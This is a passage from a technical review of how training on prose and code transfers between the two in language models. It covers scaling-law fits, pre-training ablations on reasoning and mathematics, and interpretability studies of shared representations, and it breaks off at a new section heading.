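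Chen and colleagues tested whether the prose had also helped by comparing models that started from GPT-3 with models trained from scratch. They expected the GPT-3 models to do better because HumanEval describes its problems in English. Those models learned faster but, to the researchers' surprise, ended up no better. The researchers suggest that the Python collection was so large that the head start no longer mattered.

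This is close to what the law predicts. For 12 billion parameters and about 159 billion characters of Python, D_T is about 13 billion characters, so the prose adds only about 8% to the effective data, which would be very hard to notice in the final results. If OpenAI had had only 100 million characters of Python, the same formula predicts that training on prose would have multiplied the effective data by about 36. Codex is far outside the range of the original fit in both model size and amount of code, so the agreement is reassuring but doesn't confirm the formula.

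GPT-3's score of zero also fits the formula. An effective 370 million characters of Python is only about 0.2% of what Codex trained on. A model could learn a fair amount about how Python looks from that much code and still be unable to write a working function. By the same formula, the old prose that talkie-1930-coder trained on would be worth slightly more than its practice sessions, if those sessions had the same effect as ordinary Python files.

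### Code Llama

Code Llama kept its head start from earlier training, whereas Codex had lost its own by the end of training. Rozière and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on 500 billion further tokens, 85% of them code, and trained an identical network from scratch on the same data. The network trained from scratch finished at the loss Code Llama had reached about halfway through, after 240 billion fewer tokens. The gap between the two also widened during training.

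According to the law, training on prose should have helped only as much as adding about 2% more code to a collection of this size (859 gigabytes). At least three differences could explain why the actual saving was much larger.

First, Llama 2 had already trained on code, which made up 80 billion of its 2 trillion pre-training tokens. The 240 billion tokens saved would have contained about 204 billion tokens of code, so the earlier code can't account for the whole saving if every token of code counts equally. But the network that started from scratch went through the code collection about twice, and a model probably learns more from new code than from code it has already seen.

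The comparison also counts tokens processed, while Hernandez and colleagues counted the code a model needs when training time is unlimited. Part of the saving may therefore come from the faster learning that Chen and colleagues saw. And the comparison uses the loss on the training data, which can fall partly because a model memorizes repeated data.

Finally, Hernandez and colleagues used 24 billion characters of prose, perhaps 6 billion tokens, while Llama 2's general training used over 300 times as much text. Their law has no term for the amount of prose because they never varied it. If training on far more prose reduces the code a model needs much further, the law will underestimate transfer in any modern model.

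The Code Llama experiment can't show which of these mattered most. That would take a third network, trained on 2 trillion tokens with the code removed.

### The transfer gap

Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, addressed the missing term. He wanted to know how much further general training could help with a particular kind of text, and at what point only more examples of that text would do. He fitted the following formula, which Mikami and colleagues had proposed for images in 2021:

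L = (A × p^−α + G) × f^−β + E

L is the loss on the new kind of text, p is the number of pre-training steps and f is the amount of fine-tuning data. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited fine-tuning data, since no text is fully predictable. As pre-training continues, the term A × p^−α shrinks towards zero and leaves only G inside the brackets. Barnett calls G the transfer gap. If it is small, more pre-training can replace most of the fine-tuning data that someone would otherwise have to collect.

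Barnett took 15 snapshots of a 2.8-billion-parameter model, saved at different points during pre-training, and fine-tuned each on five kinds of text, using sets of only 10 to 1,100 tokens. The transfer gap was 0.17 for recent mathematics papers, 0.55 for the genome of a domestic cat, 0.60 for company emails, 1.31 for a statistics textbook and 2.57 for an encyclopedia of an invented world.

By the last snapshot, the pre-training term for the invented encyclopedia had fallen to about 0.05, so unlimited further pre-training would remove less than 2% of the quantity in the brackets. For the mathematics papers, it would remove about 20%. The encyclopedia's smaller figure makes sense, because a model cannot learn newly invented facts from web text.

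The cat genome had a slightly smaller gap than the company emails, even though a genome is much less like web text and the model's training data had included those emails. This suggests that G is not a simple measure of distance. Barnett's explanation is that a genome contains little that the model can learn to predict, so pre-training misses little.

The two laws also disagree about how the amount of fine-tuning data affects the benefit of pre-training. In Barnett's formula, a given amount of pre-training multiplies the fine-tuning data by the same factor however much data there is, while in Hernandez and colleagues' law the factor falls steeply as the data grows. The experience with Codex supports a falling factor, though Barnett's formula may still be a good approximation for the few hundred words at a time that he tested.

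None of the five datasets was program code, so the gap between prose and code remains unknown. Adding a code dataset wouldn't have measured it, because Barnett's model was pre-trained on the same collection as GPT-J, which includes code. He suspects that larger models have smaller gaps, which would match the size effect in the earlier law, but he kept the model size fixed and so didn't test this.

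### Mixing prose into a code model's training

More recent work examines whether prose is still worth adding when a developer has plenty of code. For *Scaling Laws for Code*, Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained 117 models on code alone. The models had 0.2 to 3.8 billion parameters and trained on 2 to 128 billion tokens.

Their main finding is that code needs more data than prose. For a fixed amount of computation, a developer can train a large model on less text or a small model on more. A widely used rule for prose is about 20 tokens per parameter. For code, their fitted law put the best ratio at about 150 at the largest compute budget they tested. They suggest that code is so repetitive that a model has to train on a lot of it to encounter anything new.

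To check the prediction, they trained three larger models with equal computation. The model trained on 150 tokens per parameter had a loss of 0.2538, compared with 0.2568 at 20 and 0.2585 at 424. These results supported the prediction, but the difference was small. The model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the rule for prose, had a loss only 1.2% higher than the best one, although it used little more than a third as much code.

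Prose might supplement code when code is scarce and badly needed. Luo, Zheng and colleagues tested this by repeating all 117 runs with a mixture of 70% code and 30% prose, and again with 30% code and 70% prose. They compared runs by the number of code tokens alone, so the prose was extra data and required extra computation. Small models trained on little code had a lower loss on code with either mixture than with code alone. In a model with 0.94 billion parameters, adding prose raised the loss at every amount of code.

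The evidence that training on prose helps is weaker than it looks. The smallest models the researchers trained had 200 million parameters, and they estimated results for smaller models by extending their fitted curves downwards. The clearest gains are among these estimates, at 31.6 million parameters, and they almost vanish by 173 million. Within the range of sizes the researchers trained, prose seems to have helped little or done harm.

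Hernandez and colleagues found that larger models benefit more from prose, but they kept the amount of code fixed as model size increased, so their larger models had less code per parameter. Luo, Zheng and colleagues compared sizes at the same number of code tokens per parameter, so their larger models had more code in total. Under that condition, Hernandez and colleagues' law also implies that the benefit of prose falls with size. If the amount of code, D_F, grows in proportion to the number of parameters, N, the relative saving D_T/D_F is proportional to N^(0.18 + 0.38 − 1), or N^−0.44. Increasing both parameters and code tenfold then reduces the relative saving to 36% of its previous value.

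The studies differ on whether prose can hurt a model with a billion parameters. The order of training may explain this. A model that trains on prose first can lose some of what it learned when it moves on to Python. A model trained on a mixture has to keep predicting prose until the end, which takes up capacity it could have used for code. Even the smallest training set in the mixture runs held 2 billion tokens of code, far more than in the cases where Hernandez and colleagues found large savings. The mixture runs are therefore not evidence against a large saving when a finished prose model is trained on a small set of programs.

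A scaling law that covered training on both prose and code would have to include how many tokens of code a token of prose is worth. *ATLAS* (2025) estimates such weights between human languages, but not between prose and code.

### From lower loss to working programs

All of these laws describe loss. None of the experiments behind them measured how much less code a model needs after training on prose if the goal is to write programs that run correctly, and that saving could be quite different. Most of the characters in a Python file are easy to predict from the surrounding code. A model could lower its loss by getting better at predicting variable names and comments, where knowing English clearly helps, without getting any better at the logic. But a model trained only on Python might predict code well and still have trouble understanding a problem described in English, in which case measuring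 loss would understate the value of prose.

Other experiments show that a model's loss and the quality of its output do not always improve together. *Minimax-optimal Scaling Laws in Ridge Regression via Transfer Learning* (Shabanzadeh, Wu and Mondelli, 2026) cites translation experiments by Isik and colleagues in which more pre-training data could lower the loss without consistently improving the translations. Rozière and colleagues included 7% general prose in Code Llama's training data, partly because early experiments suggested that it raised the score on a test of short Python programs. Their smallest model had 7 billion parameters, well above the size at which Luo, Zheng and colleagues found that prose raised the loss on code.

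Researchers could measure the saving directly by training prose-first and code-only models of the same size on increasing amounts of Python and recording how much each needs to solve, say, 10% of HumanEval. Chen and colleagues made the closest comparison, but they report it for one very large collection of code, where the law predicts almost no difference. The predicted savings are largest when there is little code, but the programs written by models trained on so little might nearly all fail, so the test would have to count rare successes over many attempts.

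Model size is the other large gap in the evidence. The biggest models behind the fitted laws had roughly 1 to 4 billion parameters, and Luo, Zheng and colleagues checked their predictions on one with 6.4 billion. No published fit covers models as large as those that leading developers now train. If the 2021 law held at GPT-3's size, training a prose model on a million characters of Python, about as much text as two novels, would be as effective as training a new model on 4.3 billion. Leading developers' current models also train on code from the start, so for them it would be more useful to measure how much general training, including code, saves when they are taught a skill the developer had left out.

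## What adding or removing code does in pre-training

*To Code, or Not To Code?* (Aryabumi, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports that code made up 17% of the pre-training data for Meta's general model Llama 3, about four times its share for Llama 2. Researchers can study transfer by training otherwise similar models with and without code, then seeing which skills improve and which decline. Several results seem to contradict each other, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in what data the code replaced.

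### Replacing prose or adding to it

*How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2024) tests what code contributes to pre-training in two ways. In the "competitive" design, code and prose compete for a fixed number of tokens, so adding code means removing prose. For example, a developer could replace half of a 132-billion-token prose dataset with code, leaving 66 billion tokens of each. In the "additive" design, the developer would keep all the prose and add 132 billion tokens of code, doubling the total.

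Let f(P, C) be a model's score on some test after training on P tokens of prose and C tokens of code. The two designs measure different things when a developer brings in x tokens of code:

fixed-budget effect = f(P − x, x) − f(P, 0)

additive effect = f(P, x) − f(P, 0)

The additive effect minus the fixed-budget effect is f(P, x) − f(P − x, x), which is the value of the prose removed to keep the budget fixed. If adding the code raises a test score by 2 points and removing the prose lowers it by 3, an additive study will correctly find a gain of 2 points and a fixed-budget study will correctly find a loss of 1.

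An additive gain might come from longer training, since the model with code processes more tokens. Petty and colleagues therefore also trained prose-only models on as many tokens as the models with code. Comparing the two is again a fixed-budget comparison, with a bigger budget. The fixed-budget design is more useful to developers short of computing power, who have to give up prose to make room for code, and the additive design is more useful to those who have run out of good prose and can add code without removing any.

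A decline in an additive study is especially informative because the amount of prose stays the same, so missing prose can't explain it.

### How much slower code improves without code

Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy*, compared 52 published models with 70 million to 20 billion parameters. Thirty of these belong to DataDecide, a family of models trained on one standard mixture and on versions of it without code, without code and mathematics, or without certain other sources. Hamidieh and colleagues started from a widely used formula for the loss:

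L = L∞ + A × N^−α + B × D^−β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The last term is the part of the loss that more data can remove, and the exponent β sets how quickly it shrinks.

On HumanEval, β was 0.45 for the full mixture and 0.18 for the version without code. At those values, halving the last term takes about 4.7 times as much data if the mixture includes code, and about 47 times as much if it doesn't.

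These figures measure how well a model predicts the reference solutions, not how often its own programs run correctly. Hamidieh and colleagues chose this metric because 55% of their models solved no HumanEval problems. Models that predicted the solutions better also tended to solve more problems, but the correlation was moderate (0.54 in absolute value).

The exponents are also rough. The thirty models were spread over five mixtures, so there were only about six per mixture. Across the whole collection, larger models were generally trained on more text, which makes it hard to separate the effect of data from the effect of size. Hamidieh and colleagues found that the best value of β could vary tenfold with almost no change in how well the formula fitted. The direction of the effect is much more certain, because the models trained without code did worse at every size.

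*What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) also found that removing code from pre-training made models worse at writing working programs. When standalone code was replaced with more of everything else in the mixture, the HumanEval score of a model with 5 billion parameters fell from 48.8% to 25.0%, and that of a model with 1 billion fell from 24.4% to 2.4%. The larger model may not have learned its remaining ability from prose, because the training data still included notebooks, question-and-answer pages and other texts that mix code with explanation, so it could still learn Python directly.

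### Mathematics, books and "interference"

Hamidieh and colleagues also estimated how each kind of text affects how fast a model learns. They gave each kind an adjustment, γ, which raises or lowers the exponent β in proportion to that kind's share of the mixture. On HumanEval, γ was +0.47 for code and +1.34 for mathematics. The values were similar on MBPP, another test of short Python programs. The adjustments for books and encyclopedias were negative.

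On a test of programming, mathematics has a larger adjustment than code itself, but no mixture contained more than a few percent of mathematics. A 2% share of mathematics would raise the exponent by about 0.027, and a 10% share of code would raise it by 0.047. The estimate suggests that a small amount of mathematics is valuable, but a developer can't use it to predict what would happen if mathematics made up half of the data.

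The researchers call a negative adjustment "interference", but text with a negative γ can still reduce the loss, only more slowly than the baseline rate. The shares in a mixture must add up to 100%, so adding books means removing something else. If a billion tokens of code lowered the loss on code by 5 units and a billion tokens of novels lowered it by 1, replacing the code with novels would make the model worse at code, even though it had learned something useful from the novels.

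The version without code illustrates this, since its exponent was still positive. More data kept improving its prediction of Python solutions, even though most of that data was web prose. This fits the finding by Hernandez and colleagues that training on prose greatly reduced the amount of code a model needed when code was scarce. Some of the improvement in the version without code presumably came from the remaining mathematics and from code on ordinary web pages.

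Hamidieh and colleagues warn that their estimates are observational, so they show which mixtures go with which scores but don't by themselves establish causes. The warning matters most for books. Although the researchers distinguished eight kinds of text, the mixtures effectively varied in only two independent ways. The shares of books, legal texts and scientific papers rose and fell together, largely because two older groups of models used the same mixture. The negative adjustment for books may therefore partly reflect other features of those older models.

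To test causation, the researchers trained new models on the mixtures that their formula predicted would be best and worst for HumanEval. The best emphasized mathematics and code, and the worst emphasized books and encyclopedias. Compared with training on an even mixture, a model with 150 million parameters had 17% lower loss when trained on the best mixture and 22% higher loss when trained on the worst. The formula evidently ranks mixtures correctly at that size. But the test changed all the shares at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of books.

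Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that the benefit of mathematics for code is less dependable than the benefit of code. Their 1-billion-parameter model scored 24.4% on HumanEval with mathematics in its data and 9.2% without it. Their 5-billion-parameter model scored 48.8% with mathematics and 49.4% without it, so mathematics made almost no difference at that size.

Using a single adjustment for each kind of text also assumes that the text's value is roughly constant, which may be wrong. In *Conditional Transfer from Controlled Pretraining Mixtures to Code*, Rubin (2026) kept 70% of the training data fixed as ordinary Python files and filled the other 30% with programming requests and their solutions, machine-generated puzzles in skills such as search, planning and logical inference, or a blend. After pre-training, he fine-tuned every model in the same way on programming requests and recorded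 how many HumanEval problems each solved at least once in 20 attempts.

With only puzzles in the varied portion, the model scored 15.9%, slightly below the 16.5% for a model trained only on Python files. As Rubin replaced the puzzles with programming requests, a quarter at a time, the score rose to 18.9%, 20.7% and 22.6%, then fell to 19.5% when no puzzles were left. Puzzles therefore seem to help when they make up a quarter of the varied portion. But the gain over using no puzzles is 3.1 percentage points, or about five of the 164 problems, so the exact position of the peak is uncertain. The programming requests also had an advantage, because Rubin used the same collection for fine-tuning.

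Rubin's experiment shows that loss can be a misleading guide to choosing data, though it provides no direct evidence about prose. In some runs, he let software shift training time towards whatever material was expected to lower the loss most. The software cut the programming requests to less than 2% of the varied portion, and the resulting models scored 2.4 to 11 points lower than comparable models trained on a fixed mixture.

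### Early evidence that code helps with reasoning

Training on code might also make a model better at tasks that involve no programming. A program spells out each step and keeps track of named quantities, so learning to predict such text might help a model with other multi-step problems. By 2022, several researchers suspected that training on code explained part of the improvement in OpenAI's GPT-3 models, but outsiders couldn't test this by retraining those models without code in the training data.

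Ma, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?*, made an early attempt at a direct comparison. They trained a model with 2.6 billion parameters on 100 gigabytes of mainly Chinese text and 50 gigabytes of Python. They then compared it with an existing model of the same size that had trained on a similar amount of text and no code. The model with code did better on all four tests of general reasoning:

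| Test | Without code | With code |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 36.4% | 40.9% |
| Chinese law examination | 27.0% | 28.7% |
| School science | 45.9% | 46.1% |
| Analogies | 32.2% | 36.1% |

The gains are less impressive than the researchers suggest in their summary, where they call the improvement significant. The logic scores match 8 and 9 correct answers out of 22, so that gain is probably a single question. The science scores are practically equal. On a reading test that requires finding the answer in a passage, the F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, fell from 15.3 to 8.7. Scores on two tests of whether one sentence follows from another fell by between 1 and 2 points.

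The comparison was also uneven. By Petty and colleagues' count, the model with code trained on about 42 billion tokens and the other on about 26.5 billion. The two also had different vocabularies and training settings. Code was added on top of the prose, and no prose-only model trained for as long, so the extra training alone might explain the modest gains.

In a paper first released in 2024, Aryabumi and colleagues controlled the amount of training much better. They trained 64 models, each with either 470 million or 2.8 billion parameters. They trained their prose-only model on 400 billion tokens from a large text collection, after removing everything from GitHub and the programming forum Stack Exchange. They trained other models partly on code.

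The model that did best on 11 tests of everyday reasoning in English trained first on 200 billion tokens of code and markup, then on 200 billion tokens of text that was about 90% prose. It scored 8.8% higher than the prose-only model in relative terms, equivalent to going from 50 points to 54.4. A model that trained on half code and half prose throughout scored 3.2% higher than the prose-only model. Training on code improved scores on programming tests by up to 12 times, although the prose-only model scored very low on them.

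The order of training had a large effect on factual knowledge. A model trained first on an even mixture of prose and code, then mostly on prose, scored 4.1% higher than the prose-only model and 22.2% higher than the model that kept the even mixture to the end. These figures imply that the even mixture scored about 15% below prose alone. This estimate is rough because some of the paper's percentages don't agree with each other, but it suggests that splitting a fixed training budget evenly between prose and code leaves a model with less factual knowledge than spending it all on prose.

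Aryabumi and colleagues found that training on machine-written, verified solutions to Python problems raised reasoning scores by 9% compared with training on code from the web. In some experiments, they also counted markup such as HTML and Markdown as code, although Markdown files are often mostly prose.

### Skills that got worse

Petty and colleagues looked more closely at the losses. They trained models with 374 million parameters on web text and GitHub code. Code made up 0% to 90% of the training data when the total was fixed, and up to 50% in the additive design. They repeated each setting five times with different random starting points, so their results depend less on luck than those of the other studies.

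The clearest gain was on a task in which the model turns an English sentence into a formal expression. Given "A hedgehog ate the cake on the bed", it must label the hedgehog as the eater and the cake as the thing eaten. The hard examples put familiar phrases in new positions, such as attaching "on the bed" to the hedgehog when the model has only seen such phrases attached to grammatical objects, like the cake. A straight line fitted to the results predicts a gain of 14.7 percentage points from no code to all code with a fixed budget, and 16.5 points in the additive design. The additive runs stopped at 50% code, so the predicted gain within the tested range is about 8 points.

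Petty and colleagues found that models trained on more code got better at working out who did what to whom. They also checked whether the models had merely learned to close their brackets, and found that more code had almost no effect on whether the brackets balanced.

Arithmetic also improved, particularly with longer numbers. With a fixed budget, scores peaked when code made up 40% to 50% of the data, then tended to fall. In the additive design, they rose modestly throughout.

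But more code made the models worse at several tasks that depend on ordinary language or knowledge. They got worse at rewriting active sentences in the passive and at understanding indirect answers, such as recognizing that someone who responds to "Aren't you afraid?" with "Sharks never attack anybody" means no. They also got worse at finding the shared meaning of related words and at recalling simple facts, such as how many legs a horse has.

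These losses occurred in both designs. In the additive runs, every model was trained on the same 132 billion tokens of prose, so the models trained with code had no less English to learn from. Petty and colleagues suggest that a smaller share of prose weakens the tendencies that help a model process language. Another possibility is that a model with only 374 million parameters has little capacity to learn a second kind of text. If so, the losses might be smaller in larger models, which Petty and colleagues did not test.

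Across a large set of non-programming tasks, adding code to the training data widened the spread of results and significantly improved the upper quarter. In the fixed-budget comparison on multiple-choice questions, it made no statistically significant difference to the average. Code clearly improved some kinds of reasoning, but these results do not show that it improves reasoning in general.

### A challenge on mathematics

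Zhao and colleagues questioned whether the programs themselves are what helps. They sorted about 10 trillion tokens into seven categories and defined code narrowly, as programs without comments or explanations. They put texts that interleave code with explanation in a separate category, which they kept in every training mixture. Most of their models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few of the network's many parts.

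With the total number of training tokens fixed, the main model scored 14.4% lower on mathematics when the mixture included bare code. It scored 0.4% higher on GSM8K, a test of simple word problems, but much lower on some harder tests, including MATH (22.6% lower) and OlympiadBench, which consists of competition problems (47.2% lower).

The researchers repeated the experiment with four smaller models. The table shows each model's scores on two of the harder tests and the relative effect of code on its average across all the mathematics tests reported for it. MATH500 is a selection of 500 problems from MATH.

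| Model | MATH500, with code | MATH500, without | OlympiadBench, with code | OlympiadBench, without | Effect of code on the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 experts | 26.4 | 33.6 | 10.2 | 9.3 | −5.8% |
| 16 experts | 24.0 | 27.0 | 14.2 | 10.8 | −2.9% |
| 5 billion parameters | 38.0 | 45.4 | 15.6 | 12.9 | −3.2% |
| 1 billion parameters | 22.8 | 25.6 | 4.2 | 0.6 | −4.8% |

Code lowered the MATH500 score every time, which is reasonably good evidence of a real loss. But it raised the OlympiadBench score every time, whereas the main model's score on that test fell sharply. The average loss of 3% to 6% is also much smaller than the headline figure. Zhao and colleagues describe their conclusions as consistent across models, which is true of the average but not of the individual tests.

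The experiment may also be smaller than the collection's size suggests. The researchers describe a training run of 24,000 steps, each with 2,048 text sequences. Covering 10 trillion tokens would require sequences of about 200,000 tokens each, so the models probably trained on only a small part of the collection.

Zhao and colleagues credit the earlier gains to text that lays out its reasoning in explicit steps. To test this, they trained a simple classifier to tell code from ordinary text, then used it to find passages of mathematics that looked like code. These were mostly long solutions with separate steps, intermediate results and checks. They then replaced some of the other mathematics with these passages, keeping the total amount of mathematics the same.

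The average mathematics score rose 17.6%, while code scores barely changed. GSM8K scores fell 6.3%, perhaps because simple problems don't need such elaborate solutions. The result supports the idea that a model can get some of the supposed benefits of code from text that contains no programs. But the selected passages were more than five times as long as typical MATH problems and contained more steps of derivation. Without a comparison against passages chosen only for length or difficulty, it's hard to know whether the code-like layout caused the improvement.

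### What can be reconciled

The studies disagree partly because they define code differently. Ma and colleagues, Aryabumi and colleagues, and Petty and colleagues all used code with at least some natural language, such as comments or markup. Zhao and colleagues removed the comments and kept explained code in both mixtures, so they measured the effect of adding bare programs when the model already trains on explained ones. Petty and colleagues had speculated in 2024 that pairing programs with descriptions might matter for other tasks. If they are right, bare code could be of little use for reasoning while ordinary code files still help.

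The text that replaced the code probably matters even more for mathematics. In the earlier fixed-budget studies, code mainly replaced general prose. When Zhao and colleagues removed code, they increased every other kind of text in proportion, including mathematics. Suppose the original mixture was 20% code and 10% mathematics. Without code, mathematics would rise to 12.5%, so the model would get a quarter more practice in the skill being tested. The researchers note that code reduces the budget for mathematics. Their result is a sound guide to dividing a fixed budget, but it doesn't show that learning to program damages mathematical ability.

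The studies also used "reasoning" to mean different skills. Petty and colleagues tested multi-digit arithmetic, Aryabumi and colleagues mainly tested everyday inferences in English, and the largest losses in Zhao and colleagues' main model were on advanced mathematics. These differences also reduce an apparent conflict with Hamidieh and colleagues, who found that code and mathematics together contribute more than the sum of their separate effects. Hamidieh and colleagues tested mathematics only with GSM8K, where bare code made almost no difference in Zhao and colleagues' main model.

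Studies still disagree about how code affects everyday reasoning. With a fixed budget and an even mixture throughout, Aryabumi and colleagues found that code raised the average of their reasoning tests by 3.2%. Zhao and colleagues found that code lowered scores on HellaSwag, the test of choosing a sensible continuation, by 2.4%, and also lowered them in all four smaller models. Extra mathematics is unlikely to explain a result about everyday scenes. The difference between bare and explained code might explain the disagreement, but no one has compared the two in a single experiment.

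Such an experiment would hold the amounts of prose and mathematics constant, then add an equal amount of bare code, explained code or more prose. It would separate the effect of the code itself from the effects of explanation and extra training. Until someone runs it, the evidence supports the following estimates.

| Direction | Design | Size of effect | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code to code | Fixed budget (Zhao and colleagues; Hamidieh and colleagues) | HumanEval 48.8% with bare code and 25.0% without, at 5 billion parameters; β of 0.45 against 0.18 | High for the direction, low for the exponents |
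| Mathematics to code | Observational, with small trained models (Hamidieh and colleagues); fixed budget (Zhao and colleagues) | From a large gain to none, depending on the model | Low to moderate |
| Books and encyclopedias to code | Observational, with small trained models (Hamidieh and colleagues) | Slower progress than from other text | Moderate that they help less than code; low that they do harm |
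| Code to formal output and arithmetic | Fixed and additive (Petty and colleagues) | Up to about 13 points on the hard sentence task within the tested range | Moderate, for small models |
| Code to everyday reasoning | Fixed budget (Aryabumi and colleagues; Zhao and colleagues) | From +8.8% to about −2% | Low, since even the direction is disputed |
| Code to linguistic and factual knowledge | Fixed and additive (Petty and colleagues); fixed budget (Aryabumi and colleagues) | Usually a loss, which finishing on prose can reverse for factual knowledge | Moderate |
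| Bare code to advanced mathematics | Fixed budget (Zhao and colleagues) | Average loss of 3% to 14% across all mathematics tests | Moderate for the budget trade-off, low for actual harm |

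## What prose and programs share inside a model

Comparing models trained with and without code shows whether one skill helps another, but not what carries over. When a model trained only on novels learns Python, it might reuse patterns of which words go together, a way of tracking objects as they change, step-by-step procedures, or representations of meaning that work in any notation. How far transfer can go depends on which of these carry over, since word patterns would help mainly with names and comments, while procedures would help with a program's logic.

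### Word patterns and abstract structure

Hindle and colleagues found in 2012 that code is statistically regular, but this is weak evidence of transfer from prose because they trained separate models on code and English. Counts of which tokens follow one another in novels would help little in predicting Java, since most short runs of tokens in a Java file never occur in a novel.

A model can carry structure from one kind of data to another even if they share no words. Hu and colleagues showed in 2025 that training first on an artificial formal language can help a model more, per token, than training on natural language. Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, extended the idea to code. They trained models briefly on meaningless sequences generated by simple algorithms, such as balanced brackets or lists with the duplicates removed, and then on ordinary text. To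 predict the next closing bracket in "( [ { } ]", a model must keep track of which brackets are still open and in what order.

This warm-up added only 0.1% to 0.3% to the training data. With it, models reached the same loss using 55% of the usual amount of web prose, or 67% of the usual amount of documented code. The largest model had 1.3 billion parameters, and none trained on more than 10.5 billion tokens.

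Jiang and colleagues reset the parameters that represent individual tokens to random values before moving to real text, so the benefit can't have come from patterns in particular symbols. In smaller models with artificial test tasks, the benefit disappeared when they shuffled the warm-up sequences, which kept the symbols but destroyed their order. It also largely disappeared when they shuffled the trained parameters within each layer, so the warm-up had done more than set the parameters to a convenient size.

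Jiang and colleagues then tested which parts of the network carried the benefit of the warm-up. Language models usually alternate between attention layers, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process the information at each position separately. The researchers kept one type of layer from the warm-up and reset the other. The attention layers mattered more for Java without comments, the feed-forward layers mattered more for prose, and both were important for documented code. This evidence is causal because the researchers changed the network and measured the effect. In one small test, keeping only the attention layers gave an accuracy 80 percentage points higher than keeping everything, so the feed-forward layers had learned something that lowered accuracy.

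Abstract structure can therefore help a model with both prose and code, but a model may not learn the same structure from prose. English clauses rarely nest more than a few levels deep, and the large saving from a short warm-up suggests that models learn this structure slowly from ordinary text. That saving might shrink in models that train on trillions of tokens, just as the head start from prose shrinks when code is plentiful.

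### Keeping track of changing objects

Variables change value as a program runs, much as people and things move around in a story. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) tested whether training on code helps a model track such changes in English. The model reads a description of what seven boxes contain, followed by up to 12 changes, such as moving a map from one box to another. It must then list what each box contains.

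The researchers compared general models with versions trained further on code. The code versions of Llama 2 (13 and 70 billion parameters) and DeepSeek (7 billion) did consistently better on boxes whose contents had changed. The smaller Llama 2 and Google's Gemma gained little. Neither version of the smaller Llama 2 beat educated guessing once a box's contents had changed, and neither version of Gemma did after more than two changes.

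Further training on mathematics had no consistent effect. A 34-billion-parameter model already trained on code went from 45.5% to 47.9% on the changed boxes after mathematics training. This suggests that the improvement from code doesn't come from formal notation in general. But Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some of the mathematics datasets were far smaller than the code datasets, so the comparison is not decisive.

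The experiment did not examine the models' internals. It varied their training, which is a better test of cause than comparing unrelated models, but the code versions also trained for longer, and the comparison included no models trained on the same amount of extra prose. It also tested transfer from code to prose, not from prose to code. Kim and Schuster had earlier suggested that code may be better training for this skill because a program works only if the writer has tracked every variable correctly. If so, a prose model would start learning code with a weak form of the skill and would have to learn much of it from programs.

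### Procedures in different notations

A sentence, a formula and a Python function can all show how to find the slope of a line through two points. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) looked for the documents from which two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, had learned to solve such problems.

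The researchers used influence functions to estimate whether removing a document and retraining the model would make its answer less probable. Actually retraining it for each of millions of documents would take far too much computation. In outline, the calculation finds two changes to the parameters, one that would make the document easier to predict and one that would make the model's answer more probable. It then corrects for how strongly the rest of the training data constrains each parameter. If the two changes point in a similar direction, the document probably helped to produce the answer.

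Ruis and colleagues scored 5 million documents by their influence on each model's answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions. The answer to a factual question often appeared in the 500 most influential documents (for 55% of the questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger). The answer to a mathematical question almost never appeared there, even when it occurred elsewhere in the sample. A document that helped with one mathematical problem tended to help with others of the same type that used different numbers. For most of the slope questions, the 100 most influential documents included several that gave the method in code or mathematics.

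Code was heavily over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful documents. This fits the mixed effects of code on reasoning in the pre-training experiments.

The influence scores are estimates of causal effect, so the researchers checked them by removing highly ranked documents from a fine-tuning set and training the smaller model again. Its accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number of documents at random. This supports the method for fine-tuning, but pre-training involves much more data and cruder approximations. The study is good evidence that models learn general methods from text, including code, and apply them in answers that explain each step in English. It doesn't test whether models can also learn a method from prose and apply it in code.

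### What the middle layers contain

A Llama model with 7 billion parameters passes each token through 32 layers. Each layer adjusts a long list of numbers called the hidden state, and after the last layer the model converts this list into probabilities for the next token. Researchers can apply the same conversion at a middle layer to find out which word the hidden state is closest to, a technique called the logit lens.

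*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model represents similar meanings in similar ways, whatever the language or notation. When Llama 2 processed a comma in a Python list, such as the last one in "[1.0, 2.0,", the representations in its middle layers were close to the English word "and", although the correct continuation was another number. Across 6,923 such commas, "and" scored higher than "or" or "not". When the model was about to fill in a function's inputs, the representations in its early and middle layers were closer to the name of the input, such as "end", than to the expression the program needed. They became closer to the expression only in the final layers.

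A hidden state can resemble a word without that resemblance affecting the output, so Wu and colleagues also changed the hidden states. In Python, "range(5)" and "range(0, 5)" produce the same numbers, but only the second includes the starting point. They took 159 calls of the first kind, subtracted the model's representation of "end" from its representation of "start", and added the difference to the hidden state at a middle layer, just after the opening bracket. With a strong enough change, the model switched to the second form in up to 67% of cases.

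The middle layers therefore influence the code that Llama 2 writes, and ordinary English words can steer them. But "start" and "end" are also common names in the Python programs and manuals that Llama 2 was trained on, so it could have learned this connection from code, without general prose.

Comparing whole functions with their English descriptions would be a stronger test, but Wu and colleagues report that the two often corresponded too loosely to produce similar hidden states. They had more success comparing single sentences with a logical notation. The hidden state for a sentence like "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake" was closer to the correct logical form than to one with the two names swapped, so the similarity didn't depend only on shared words. There is good evidence for a shared representation of who did what to whom, at least in the Llama models, but not for a shared representation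 of what an entire program does.

### Removing neurons

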